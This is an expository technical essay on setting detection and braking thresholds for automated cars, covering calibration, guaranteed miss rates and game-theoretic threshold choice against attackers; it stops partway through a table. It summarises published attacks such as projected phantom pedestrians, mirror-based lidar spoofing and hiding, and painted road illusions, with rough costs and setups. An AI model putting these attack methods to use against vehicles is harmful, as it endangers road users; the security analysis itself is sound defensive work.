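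Taylor and colleagues count every labelled object equally, so their λ gives a missed car on the far side of the street the same weight as a missed pedestrian in the lane. Before using the cost ratio for braking as λ, an engineer has to restrict the count to objects that would change what the automated car does.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a ghost can be dangerous when the car is going fast, brakes hard and has another car behind it. Some later work that builds on their model drops this possibility. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues do not consider false positives safety-critical and treat the resulting braking as a matter of comfort. Weast also calls false positives uncomfortable, and argues that they will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance.

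That condition fails in the running case, where the follower needs a gap of about 24 m and has 13.9 m. Weast notes that human drivers often follow too closely. Under the formal model, the follower would be responsible for the crash, which may be fair, but the people in both cars can still be hurt. An engineer who counts only crashes that are the car's fault will set C_false too low, and the car will brake on evidence that is too weak.

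### When confidence scores are not probabilities

The rule p > 0.001 requires a probability, and a detector's confidence score is a probability only if someone has calibrated it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey, warns that detectors can become overconfident or underconfident when conditions differ from those in training, and that this miscalibration can vary with the object's class and size.

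With a threshold near zero, the very low scores matter most. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example of an image classifier for vehicles that produces scores too close to 0 and 1. Suppose such a system gives a score of 0.0001 to shapes that turn out to be people one time in 100. A car with a threshold of 0.001 would ignore them, even though the true chance of a person is ten times the threshold. Overconfidence at the low end therefore causes missed detections. It matters little at the high end, because the car would brake anyway.

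Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn a detector's output into probabilities. On ordinary driving images that this model had not learned from, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of real objects was 0.11 percentage points. That is very good for most purposes, but it is about as large as the threshold of 0.001, or 0.1%. An object scored at 0.001 could therefore be real once in 500 times or once in 5,000. Checking this directly takes a lot of labelled data, because even 10,000 candidates with a true probability of 0.001 would include only ten real objects on average, and chance alone would often produce seven or 13.

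In fog, the same model was clearly underconfident. The cut-off for λ = 10 is a predicted probability of 9.1%, but 17% of detections near that cut-off were real. A system set to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss would in effect have accepted only about five, in the conditions where objects are easiest to miss. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) also found that confidence became less reliable outside the weather of the training data, particularly in low visibility. The mismatch was largest for DETR, a transformer-based detector.

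Recalibration can correct such errors, but the usual methods need labelled data from the conditions in which the car will drive. An engineer can also skip the probabilities and choose the score threshold that gives the lowest total cost on labelled images. Elkan recommends this when a classifier ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme. The result still depends on how well those images represent the road.

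Neither method helps with an object that the detector never reports, because that object has no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that work on calibration mostly concerns reported objects, so a car's confidence that the space between them is empty can be too high. Taylor and colleagues kept every detection with a score of at least 0.001, and the detector still missed 11% to 18% of the objects, which no score threshold can recover.

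### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal risk control is a way to set a threshold that keeps the average miss rate within a chosen budget, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use it to set a detector's confidence threshold before they correct the positions and classes of the detected objects. Taylor and colleagues apply the thresholding step to driving images. They take n labelled images and calculate, for each possible threshold, the average share of objects missed per image. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

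(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The added 1 covers the worst case for the next image, in which the detector misses everything. This keeps the expected share missed in a new image within the budget, provided that the image comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. With 128 fog images and a budget of 20%, the average share missed on those images can be at most 19.4%. A stricter budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 images, even if the detector misses nothing in any of them.

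Meeting the guarantee can produce many false detections. Taylor and colleagues tested a budget of 20% missed objects on two sets of road images. In DAWN, which contains images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate at about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. In BDD100K, a larger set of driving images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the night-time miss rate back within the budget, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. The number is probably so high because the budget is close to the share of objects that the detector never finds, so the threshold has to fall almost to its minimum.

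At ten images a second, 117 false detections per image is more than 1,000 a second. Most would lie outside the car's path or vanish before the tracker confirmed them. But the tracker and the corridor check can also remove real objects, so a guarantee for the detector's output does not cover the braking decision. The 20% miss rate includes objects that don't matter to the car, so it does not mean that the car would hit one pedestrian in five.

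Guaranteeing a miss rate is also a different goal from minimizing expected cost. When evidence is poor, as it is at night, minimizing cost leads to more misses and more false detections, whereas holding the miss rate fixed means that all the extra errors are false detections. Taylor and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each kind of weather barely changed total cost, which stayed between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. They plan to combine the two goals by using the user's λ unless a higher one is needed to stay within the miss budget, but they have not yet evaluated this. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the weather, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

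### What the calculation takes as fixed

All these methods assume that future data will resemble past data. Elkan's correction lets π change but assumes that the score distributions of real objects and non-objects stay fixed. The conformal guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure sensing errors against a distribution recorded from many human drivers and argue that the car's own behaviour changes that distribution only slightly.

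Weather already strains this assumption, but an attacker, unlike fog, can respond to the threshold an engineer chooses. A projected pedestrian is a non-object designed to score like a real pedestrian, so the bell curve centred on 0 no longer describes it. The attacker also decides how many such candidates appear and where, so the value of π measured in ordinary traffic does not apply there. An attacker who wants to hide a real pedestrian can push that person's score below the threshold, which shifts the other curve. The likelihood-ratio rule would still be correct if the engineer knew the new distributions and the new π, but the attacker can change them after the engineer has set the threshold.

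## Establishing which errors an attacker can cause

How much an attacker can change the odds of an error depends on the target car's sensors and software, so an engineer needs to know which attacks have worked on real vehicles. Since 2020, researchers have made both a production car and a research car brake for phantom objects. They have also hidden objects from cars' sensors, but the evidence that this makes a real car crash is much weaker. Real objects beside the road can also stop a car whose perception makes no mistake.

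### Phantoms that fool a camera

In 2020, Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested two commercial driver-assistance products: a Tesla Model X, which can brake by itself, and the Mobileye 630, which alerts the driver. They report that a projected pedestrian made the Tesla brake and that a projected road sign made the Mobileye give false notifications. The Tesla slowed from 18 mph (29 km/h) to 14 mph on a closed road. On its own, this slowdown is mild. A driver following one second behind, with the 1.75 s reaction time used earlier, would lose about 3 m of an 8 m gap.

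A second demonstration had a stronger effect. The team inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a roadside screen to simulate a hacked digital billboard, and a Tesla with newer hardware stopped in the middle of the road.

The images did not have to stay visible for long. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that an exposure of 0.42 s reliably fooled the Tesla and an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye. The Tesla figure comes from a test that varied how long a projected stop sign stayed visible. The car recognised every sign shown for longer than 0.416 s and some shown for less. The test measured sign recognition, and the car may need to see a pedestrian for longer before it brakes.

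The sources give different durations for the sign in the billboard test. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues say that the Tesla stopped for a sign lasting 125 ms. The WIRED article gives that figure for the Mobileye, and half a second for the signs hidden in billboard videos. The longer exposure also fits the Tesla's recognition test better, so it is probably correct.

Short exposures mainly help the attacker to escape the driver's notice. With a driverless car, an attacker has less reason to be so brief.

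The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a projected figure has no depth for them to measure. The car braked anyway, "probably" because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, according to Nassi and colleagues. Under such a policy, the car acts on what the camera detects even when the other sensors detect nothing. This explanation is a conjecture about Tesla's software in 2020. In its reply to the team, as quoted by WIRED, Tesla said only that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over.

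The conjecture is plausible, because such a policy follows from the expected-cost rule when a miss is much worse than false braking. But the car would behave the same way if its software never checked pedestrians against the radar, whether by design or by oversight. The billboard test can't distinguish these explanations, because radar can't recognize a stop sign. Tesla also switched to cameras alone in mid-2021, and the conjecture can't apply to cars without radar. The explanation and the exposure times may not hold for current Teslas, because changes to their software and sensors could have made them easier or harder to fool.

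Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars. These cars use lidar, which measures distance and does not detect the image on a billboard. The Ben-Gurion team had not tested any such car.

### Phantoms that fool a lidar

A lidar can't be fooled by a picture, but a mirror can mislead it. The sensor works out distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, and it assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the pulse bounces off a mirror, hits a real surface and comes back the same way, the sensor reports:

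measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the surface

The car's lidar places the reflected surface at the measured distance in the direction of the mirror, where the road may be empty. The phantom is therefore a displaced copy of something real, produced by the car's own laser light.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested this on a Kia Soul fitted with a lidar and running Autoware. With the software in full control at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. They do not say how many attempts failed, so their results show that the attack can work, but not how often.

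The detector's confidence had little influence on the outcome. It labelled the weakest phantom "unknown" with low confidence, but the software still treated it as an obstacle. It labelled denser phantoms as a car, with 65% and then 74% confidence. The Ben-Gurion team could only guess at a Tesla's policy, but these researchers could observe each stage of the software, and they saw it act on an object it could not identify. A strict score threshold for known classes would not have prevented this, because the "unknown" category bypassed it.

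The geometry determined when the phantom appeared. In some runs it appeared well before a turn, and the car had plenty of room to stop. In others it appeared only a few metres ahead, and the car braked abruptly. An attacker who wants a rear-end crash would prefer the phantom to appear late. In the running example, the emergency braking system of Hiratsuka and colleagues would brake fully for a phantom that appears closer than about 22 m.

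At 8 km/h a car needs only about 0.3 m to stop, so nobody was in danger during the test. Yahia and colleagues studied the rear-end crash in simulation, where the car braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second and the car behind hit it in all three configurations they list. They call this a high-speed collision, which overstates it. They also expect driverless cars to approach junctions at 10 to 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a driver one second behind with a reaction time of 1.75 s would hit the stopped car before braking. The impact would be at 20 km/h, compared with 46 km/h in the running case.

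Yahia and colleagues ran the experiments in dry, clear weather with one family of spinning lidars. They did not test higher speeds, at which the phantom would be visible for a shorter time.

### An illusion painted on the road

A projection is hard to see in daylight. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) studied a phantom that does not need darkness. It is a distorted drawing on the road that looks like a vehicle to a camera at the right distance and height, as in three-dimensional street art. They studied it only in simulation.

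The headline result is that the detector confidently mistook the drawing for a vehicle in more than 90% of frames in the best conditions and 60% to 80% in poor ones. These rates do not measure whether a car braked. The illusion works only at close range, starting 6 to 10 m away. Averaged over distances from 9 m to 3 m, the rate was 71% in sunshine, 63% at night and 56% in rain.

Shuvo and Hossain designed the drawing using one detector and then tested it on four others. Its average success rate over the same stretch ranged from 71% for Faster R-CNN to 27% for RetinaNet. An attacker would therefore not need to know exactly which detector a car uses, although these detectors are all several years old and production systems may respond differently.

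Whether the car brakes depends on what happens after detection. At 50 km/h, it covers the last 8 m in 0.58 s. A system that needs six samples in a row at ten frames a second, like that of Hiratsuka and colleagues, would confirm the drawing just before the car drove over it, if at all. A quicker system could start braking but would soon stop detecting the illusion. If it then released the brakes, the car would have slowed by less than 10 km/h. If it instead held the alarm until it had detected nothing for five seconds, as Autoware's *Collision Detector* does, half a second of illusion could lead to a full stop.

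Shuvo and Hossain also considered cars that warn each other by radio. They assumed that a deceived car would broadcast an emergency message, and simulated the resulting congestion on the network. At worst, the information reaching other cars was 68% older than normal with 60 vehicles and 89% older with 120. Real warnings could then arrive late, so one false detection might affect cars that never passed the drawing. That depends on how many cars exchange such messages and whether they send them based on a single camera.

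Phantoms can cause errors other than braking. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected lane lines made small laboratory robots steer off course. Those robots used a single camera and had no defences, so the result is weak evidence about production cars.

### Real objects that stop the planner

Some attacks use real objects instead of phantoms. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles beside the road, that make a planner stop or abandon a manoeuvre. The car perceives these objects correctly, but its planner wrongly treats them as relevant.

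Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, needs to distinguish excessive caution from reasonable caution, such as stopping for a box in the middle of the lane. The researchers wrote rules, called planning invariants, that describe conditions under which added objects should not change a driving decision, for example because the objects are entirely off the road. PlanFuzz generates scenes that satisfy these conditions and checks whether the planner changes its decision anyway. To search efficiently, it measures how close each scene comes to triggering a change and develops the closest ones further.

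Wan and colleagues started from 11,912 scenes and tested three planners from Autoware and Apollo, another open-source driving system. They found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. The team checked the flaws by hand and found no false alarms. They also used simulations and recordings from real vehicles to show a car stopping permanently on an empty road because of off-road boxes, and a car giving up a necessary lane change because another vehicle was following it.

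One flaw in Apollo shows how this can happen. The planner starts with the full width of the lane and moves the edges inwards to keep 0.4 m clear of every stationary obstacle. If the remaining space is narrower than the car (2.11 m), the planner marks the lane as blocked. The buffer makes sense for objects the car might scrape, but the planner also applies it to objects outside the lane. These objects can therefore cause it to mark the lane as blocked even though the car would fit.

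This problem has to be fixed in the planner, for instance in how it applies its safety buffer. Even a perfect detector would report the same boxes in the same places, and the planner would reach the same decision. Tests that count only false detections would also miss the problem, because the detections are all correct.

The harm also differs from that of a phantom attack. A rear-end crash is possible when the car first brakes, but if the car stops permanently, the delay and the blocked road may matter more. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the car stop in front of a fire station. An estimate of C_false based only on rear-end crashes leaves out the harm from delay and blocked roads.

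Commercial planners may have similar flaws, but this is less certain. Wan and colleagues suspect they do, because one fatal crash can harm a company far more than many needless stops. They cite a video of a Waymo car that was stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that did not block its way. Help from a remote operator made the problem worse, and staff eventually had to come to the car. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, which suggests the planner was at fault, but Waymo had not published a cause.

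There is no sign that anyone placed those cones to trap the car, but people do exploit the caution of driverless cars. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers "bullied" their vehicles. Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away at stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their cautious driving. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. It is reasonable for a car to stay put with an unknown object on its bonnet, so changing the braking threshold would not prevent this. These incidents show that some people will stop robotaxis on purpose and can do it without a projector or a mirror.

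### Hiding a real object

A hiding attack has to defeat every sensor that could reveal the object and keep doing so until the car can no longer stop. In the running case, the car detects the pedestrian at 40 m and has about 1.7 s to spare before it needs full braking. An attacker who hides the pedestrian for less than that may cause hard braking but not an impact.

In the clearest recent example of a real object disappearing, Yahia and colleagues used a mirror to deflect laser pulses away from a traffic cone in front of their car. They tried four configurations twice each, and the cone was missing from the lidar data every time. In Autoware's map of the surroundings, the cone's position changed from occupied to free. Because the pulses returned from other surfaces instead, the data looked like ordinary open ground, and a check for gaps would find nothing suspicious.

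This is strong evidence that a mirror can hide an object from the lidar, but much weaker evidence that it can cause a crash. The car stood still in the initial trials, and the researchers did not test whether it would drive into the cone. A 50 cm cone is also easier to conceal than a walking adult, and Yahia and colleagues expect a camera to detect an object that the mirror hides only from the lidar.

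The 2025 highway tests described earlier come closer to measuring harm. More than a quarter of the runs ended in a collision, even though the vehicle ahead went undetected only briefly. A brief detection failure can therefore be enough to cause a crash when the vehicles are close together.

According to the WIRED article, a Chinese team showed as early as 2016 that it could use radio, sound and light to hide objects from the sensors of a production car, a Tesla. Yahia and colleagues also cite later attacks that remove objects from lidar data by using reflective materials or exploiting weaknesses in a sensor's firmware. Some attacks on lidar fire laser pulses at the sensor, which requires precise timing and a clear line of sight.

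An attack that often fools a detector does not always cause a crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. To illustrate why, suppose an attack makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 70% of frames, with each frame independent of the others. At ten frames a second, the car still detects the pedestrian in about five of the 17 frames in the spare 1.7 s.

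A tracker that confirms an object after any three detections will confirm the pedestrian in time in about 92% of cases, while one that requires six detections in a row will do so in less than 1%. Whether the same attack on the same detector succeeds therefore depends largely on the tracker's confirmation rule. Real misses tend to cluster, because an attack that works at one distance will probably work a metre further on, so the first tracker would be less reliable than the calculation suggests.

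Shuvo and Hossain offer the only direct comparison between adding an object and altering a real one. They tested their road drawing against ShapeShifter, an attack that changes the appearance of stop signs so that detectors misread or miss them. The drawing's average success rate was 71%, and ShapeShifter's was 15%. This suggests that creating a false object may be easier than disguising a real one. But the researchers were comparing their own attack with an older one that has a different aim, over distances that suit the drawing.

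### Comparing the two kinds of attack

The table compares phantom and hiding attacks. It leaves out real objects that stop the planner, because they don't deceive any sensor. The harm figures come from the illustrative running case.

| | Phantom attack | Hiding attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Little for a projection; more for breaking into a billboard | Little for a mirror in front of a fixed object; specialist knowledge for laser attacks |
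| Cost | A few hundred dollars for a projection, according to Nassi and colleagues; about $60 for the mirrors of Yahia and colleagues | Similar for mirrors; laser attacks need specialised equipment |
| Repeatability over many cars | High if the image or drawing stays in place and the cars have similar software | Possible with a fixed object; difficult with a pedestrian, who moves |
| Traces left | None at the scene for a projection, though the car may have recorded it; mirrors and paint remain until someone removes them | Mirrors and altered objects remain until someone removes them; light and radio signals leave nothing behind |
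| Harm per success | With full braking and a follower one second behind, a rear impact at about 46 km/h; with an empty road behind, a jolt | Pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, with about a 10% risk of death and a slightly more than even risk of serious or fatal injury |
| Evidence on real vehicles | A Tesla slowed for a pedestrian and stopped for a sign; a car running Autoware stopped at 8 km/h | A cone vanished from a real car's lidar data; a team hid objects from a Tesla's sensors in 2016; neither result establishes how often a car would crash |

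A successful hiding attack does more harm to the person in front of the car, but phantom attacks are better supported by evidence and easier to repeat. A billboard can show the same image to every passing car. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker needs one in the right place, and the attack has to keep working as both the person and the car move.

The two attacks also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. If a car hits someone, investigators will probably examine its recordings and may find that its sensors were deceived. There may be no investigation if a car brakes for a phantom and nobody hits it, so counts based on crash investigations would tend to miss phantom attacks in particular.

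No one knows how often people try either attack on public roads. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks on cars' perception had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They attributed this to the risk that attackers would reveal their identity, and argued that phantoms lower that risk because an attacker can stay away from the scene. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns only the opportunity to attack, not how many people want to. Researchers suggest motives ranging from mischief and extortion to sabotage by a business rival, but they don't estimate how common any of them is.

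The success rate of a single attempt is nearly as uncertain. The Tesla and Autoware tests were demonstrations on closed roads or in a car park, where the researchers controlled the car's approach and could adjust the attack until it worked. An attacker targeting a stranger's car can't choose its speed or lane, and another vehicle may block the view. An engineer can use these experiments to decide which attacks to defend against, but has to assume a range of values for both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

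## Choosing the threshold when an attacker picks the error

The rule for weighing ordinary errors assumes that the mix of objects on the road and the spread of their scores are fixed. An attacker can learn the threshold and then cause whichever error does more damage. An engineer can still calculate a best threshold, but the problem is now a two-player game against the attacker.

### Balancing the attacker's two options

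The engineer first sets a threshold t and ships it in every car. The attacker then learns t and chooses between a phantom attack and a hiding attack. Assuming the attacker knows t is realistic because anyone can buy or hire the car and test it, much as the Ben-Gurion team measured how long a projected sign had to stay visible.

Let f(t) be the chance that a phantom makes the car brake, and h(t) the chance that a hiding attack stops it from braking. One kind of attack may be easier than the other, so let n be the number of phantom attempts that cost the attacker as much effort as one hiding attempt. Effort includes money, skill and the risk of getting caught. For the same effort, the attacker can then do one of two amounts of expected harm:

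hiding: C_miss × h(t)

phantoms: n × C_false × f(t)

A higher threshold helps hiding and hurts phantoms, so the first amount rises with t and the second falls. If phantoms do more harm at the current threshold, the engineer can reduce the worst case by raising it. If hiding does more harm, the engineer should lower it. The worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

C_miss × h(t) = n × C_false × f(t)

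This is a minimax rule, because it minimises the maximum harm that the attacker can do.

In the earlier example, scores centred on 0 for harmless candidates and 4 for real objects, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the best threshold was 2. Suppose a phantom attack raises a harmless candidate's score by 2 and a hiding attack lowers a real object's score by 1. The attacked scores then centre on 2 and 3. At a threshold of 2, both error rates are 2.3% without an attack, but a phantom attack makes the car brake 50% of the time and a hiding attack succeeds 16% of the time.

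If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as false braking and both attacks take the same effort, the attacker will choose to hide real objects. Counting one false braking as one unit of harm, a hiding attempt does 159 units of expected harm and a phantom attempt does 0.5. To make the two attacks equally harmful, the engineer has to lower the threshold to about −0.1. A hiding attack then succeeds about one time in 1,000 and a phantom attack 98% of the time, so each attempt does about one unit of expected harm. But the car also brakes for 54% of all harmless candidates when nobody is attacking it, which makes it unusable. Ordinary errors then do about 539,000 units of harm per million candidates, up from 45,000.

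### What cheap phantoms change

The two attacks probably don't take the same effort, because phantoms are easier to repeat. If 200 phantom attempts take as much effort as one hiding attempt (n = 200), the effective harm ratio falls from 1,000:1 to 5:1. The attacker's payoffs from the two attacks are then equal near a threshold of 1.8, where phantoms succeed 58% of the time and hiding succeeds 11.5% of the time. Nobody has measured n, so the table shows several values. Its last two columns give the error rates without an attack.

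| Phantom attempts per hiding attempt | Effective harm ratio | Balanced threshold | Phantoms succeed | Hiding succeeds | Harmless candidates braked for | Real objects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | −0.1 | 98% | 0.1% | 54% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 20 to 1 | 1.2 | 78% | 3.9% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 5 to 1 | 1.8 | 58% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% | 0.6% | 6.7% |

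The presence of an attacker is therefore not enough reason to raise the threshold. In this example, the balanced threshold stays below the original 2 unless the attacker can make more than about 320 phantom attempts with the effort of one hiding attempt. An engineer who makes the car less sensitive after reading about projected pedestrians may make hiding attacks easier, and those are more harmful.

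An attacker's timing can instead raise the threshold. If another car is close behind for a fifth of the driving time, as in the earlier illustration, a well-timed false stop does five times the average harm of an accidental one. Two hundred well-timed phantoms then count as 1,000 accidental ones, and the balanced threshold rises to 2.5. Whether the threshold rises or falls depends on how easily an attacker can create phantoms, how well the attacker can time them and how much each attack shifts the scores.

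### When no threshold helps

Suppose the attacker builds a better phantom, which raises a harmless candidate's score by 3 instead of 2. Hiding still lowers a real object's score by 1. Both kinds of attacked score now centre on 3 and have the same spread, so the score can't be used to distinguish a phantom from a hidden pedestrian.

At any threshold, the success rates of the two attacks now add up to 100%, so raising the threshold enough to cut the phantoms' success rate by ten percentage points raises the hiding attack's rate by ten. The score no longer helps the car tell the two attacks apart, and against them the car would do just as well to brake at random with a fixed probability. The engineer can still balance the harms. At a harm ratio of 5 to 1, phantoms then succeed 83% of the time and hiding 17%, and the worst case is 167 units of harm, compared with 116 when phantoms raised the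 score by only 2.

The same happens if each attack shifts the score by 2, or if phantoms shift it by 1 and hiding by 3. The scores coincide whenever the two shifts add up to 4, the distance between the original centres. An attacker who can shift the scores further only needs to make them match.

*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) proves a general result of this kind for a defender who must decide which of two known random sources produced a long sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. The sources are memoryless, meaning each symbol is independent of the ones before it. An attacker knows which source is active and can alter the sequence, up to an average distortion per symbol of Δ0 for one source and Δ1 for the other. The defender's decision may depend only on how often each symbol occurs.

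Tondi and colleagues call two sources indistinguishable if no defence can make both error probabilities shrink exponentially as the sequence grows. They measure the difference between the sources by the earth mover's distance, the least average change needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if moving soil from one pile to another. If the distortion measure is a metric (it behaves like an ordinary distance), the sources are indistinguishable exactly when:

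earth mover's distance ≤ Δ0 + Δ1

The attacker's total capacity matters, not how it is divided between the two sources. In the score example, the original distributions are 4 apart. Shifts of 2 and 1 add up to 3, which is less than that distance, while shifts of 3 and 1 add up to 4 and reach it.

The score example is only an analogy. It uses a single score on a continuous scale, while the theorem concerns very long sequences drawn from finite alphabets. The theorem also requires independent observations, and successive camera frames aren't independent. The analogy still shows why collecting more of the same evidence may not help. Enough independent observations can separate the attacked distributions if they differ, but if they coincide, an hour of observations is no better than one frame, and the engineer needs a different kind of evidence.

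In the original example, with shifts of 2 and 1, using the balanced threshold of 1.8 is equivalent to an ordinary likelihood-ratio test on the attacked scores. A score of 1.8 is half as likely to come from a hidden object as from a phantom. The same threshold would be best against an attacker who puts about 71% of the effort into creating phantoms and 29% into hiding objects.

Recent theory often uses likelihood-ratio tests in the same way. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) selects the test's threshold to minimise the worst-case error probability. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) builds a test from one fixed pair of distributions and bounds both error probabilities for every adversary strategy. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) limits the detector's number of memory states and lets the adversary see the current state before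 choosing how to generate the next observation. A tracker that stores only a count of recent detections has a similar memory limit.

### Leader–follower thresholds

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) use a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds, to choose a threshold for detecting tampered sensors in a water network (*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*). The operator commits to a threshold, and the attacker, who knows it, chooses when to start the attack. A lower threshold catches the attack sooner but raises more false alarms. The operator's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms over 24 hours plus the damage done before detection, which is greater when people are using more water.

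For each possible threshold, the algorithm finds the most damaging time for an attack to start, then picks the threshold with the smallest total loss. When each false alarm counts for 8 units, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours, and the loss is 181.9. Letting the threshold change during the day, where each change counts for 10 units, reduces the loss by 24%, to 138.9. The detector becomes very sensitive when demand is high and is much less sensitive before that.

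A car could do something similar by braking on weaker evidence near a school and requiring stronger evidence when someone is following closely. The cost rule for ordinary errors supports both adjustments. But an attacker on the road can cause false alarms, unlike the attacker in the water network. If the threshold drops from 2 to 1 near schools, a phantom's success rate there rises from 50% to 84%, so an attacker would put the projector there. If the threshold rises from 2 to 3 when another car is close behind, an accomplice can follow the target closely and raise the success rate of hiding from 16% to 50%. Each adjustment therefore has to pass the minimax calculation for the conditions an attacker can seek out or create.

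*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) examines what happens when a defender doesn't anticipate tampering. Neyman–Pearson detection limits one error rate, usually the false alarm rate, and then makes the other as small as possible. Hu and colleagues let an attacker distort the data at a penalty that grows with the distortion. They compare a passive detector, which assumes the data is untampered, with a proactive one, which expects an attacker.

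Let D be the passive detector's detection rate without an attack, and let λ be the weight of the attacker's penalty. By their solution, the attack reduces the detection rate to:

D × k / (D × k + 1 − D), with k = e^(−1/λ)

A detector that normally finds 97.7% of real objects, as in the score example, would find 94% with λ = 1 and only 22% with λ = 0.2. As the penalty approaches zero, so does the detection rate. The proactive detector, which bases its test on the distorted distributions, outperforms the passive one but still does worse than a detector that faces no attacker.

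An engineer who sets a threshold from ordinary driving logs and never revises it is building a passive detector. But the attacker in this model gains only from missed detections, so a more sensitive detector carries no risk of phantoms in it. A car needs a model like that of Tondi and colleagues, in which the attacker can cause both missed detections and phantoms. In network security, some intruders likewise disguise harmful traffic to evade a detector, while others flood it with fake suspicious traffic to overwhelm it.

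### Randomised thresholds

If the attacker exploits a known threshold, it seems natural to make it unpredictable. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) show in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that this can work well in network security. In one example, an attacker wants to guess passwords as fast as possible without triggering an alarm. With a fixed threshold, the attacker stays just below it. If the defender sometimes uses a stricter threshold, fast guessing becomes risky and the attacker slows down.

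The defender picks the threshold at random, announcing the probability of each one but not which is in use. On 34 performance curves from a real intrusion detector, randomizing reduced the defender's losses by an average of 15% compared with the best fixed threshold, with reductions ranging from 5% to 20%. In one worked case, the defender used the highest threshold 54% of the time, but the occasional strict ones were enough to make the attacker choose an attack less than half as strong.

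In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) model an attacker who gains more from some attacks than from others and is penalised if detected. They find that the defender must randomise among a small set of threshold rules. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that the defender should choose randomly among threshold rules.

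Randomising the threshold leads an attacker to choose a weaker attack only if the attacker has a reason to hold back. In a phantom attack, the attacker wants the car to react, so they make the projected pedestrian as convincing as possible. Someone hiding a real pedestrian also wants the strongest effect available, so randomising does not weaken either attack.

In the score example, randomising the threshold makes matters worse. Suppose the car uses a threshold of 0.8 half the time and 2.8 the other half, instead of always using 1.8. On average, phantoms succeed slightly less often, 55% of the time instead of 58%, but hiding succeeds 22% of the time instead of 11.5%. With 200 phantom attempts per hiding attempt, the worst-case harm nearly doubles, from 116 to 217 units.

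Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that randomising between classifiers helps when an attacker could fool each one separately but not all of them with the same change. They compare this to matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. Thresholds on a single score don't create this situation, because a phantom that clears the highest threshold also clears the lower ones. For yes-or-no decisions, they also prove that some fixed classifier does at least as well as any randomised one against an attacker who can change each input by a limited amount. A car with several detectors that have different weaknesses should therefore combine their outputs instead of picking one detector at random.

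Random braking would also be hard to justify to the public. Two pedestrians could step out in identical conditions, and the car could brake for one and hit the other because of a random number. Ordinary sensor noise can produce the same outcome, but the manufacturer did not add that noise on purpose. Investigators would also find it harder to tell whether a car that failed to brake was faulty. A large reduction in harm might outweigh these objections, but randomising the threshold on a single score does not achieve one.

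### When the attacker's aim is unknown

The minimax rule assumes an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible. Real attackers may have more limited aims, and some would be horrified if anyone died. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise worst-case models as too pessimistic, because a defence against the worst attacker can perform poorly against a more typical one.

In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) propose adversarial risk analysis as an alternative to the game-theoretic approach. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and do, then minimises the expected loss. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that an attacker will use only phantoms and a 20% chance that the attacker will try to hide a pedestrian. With 200 phantom attempts per hiding attempt, a threshold of about 2.3 minimises expected harm.

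| Threshold | Harm if the attacker uses phantoms | Harm if the attacker hides a pedestrian | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
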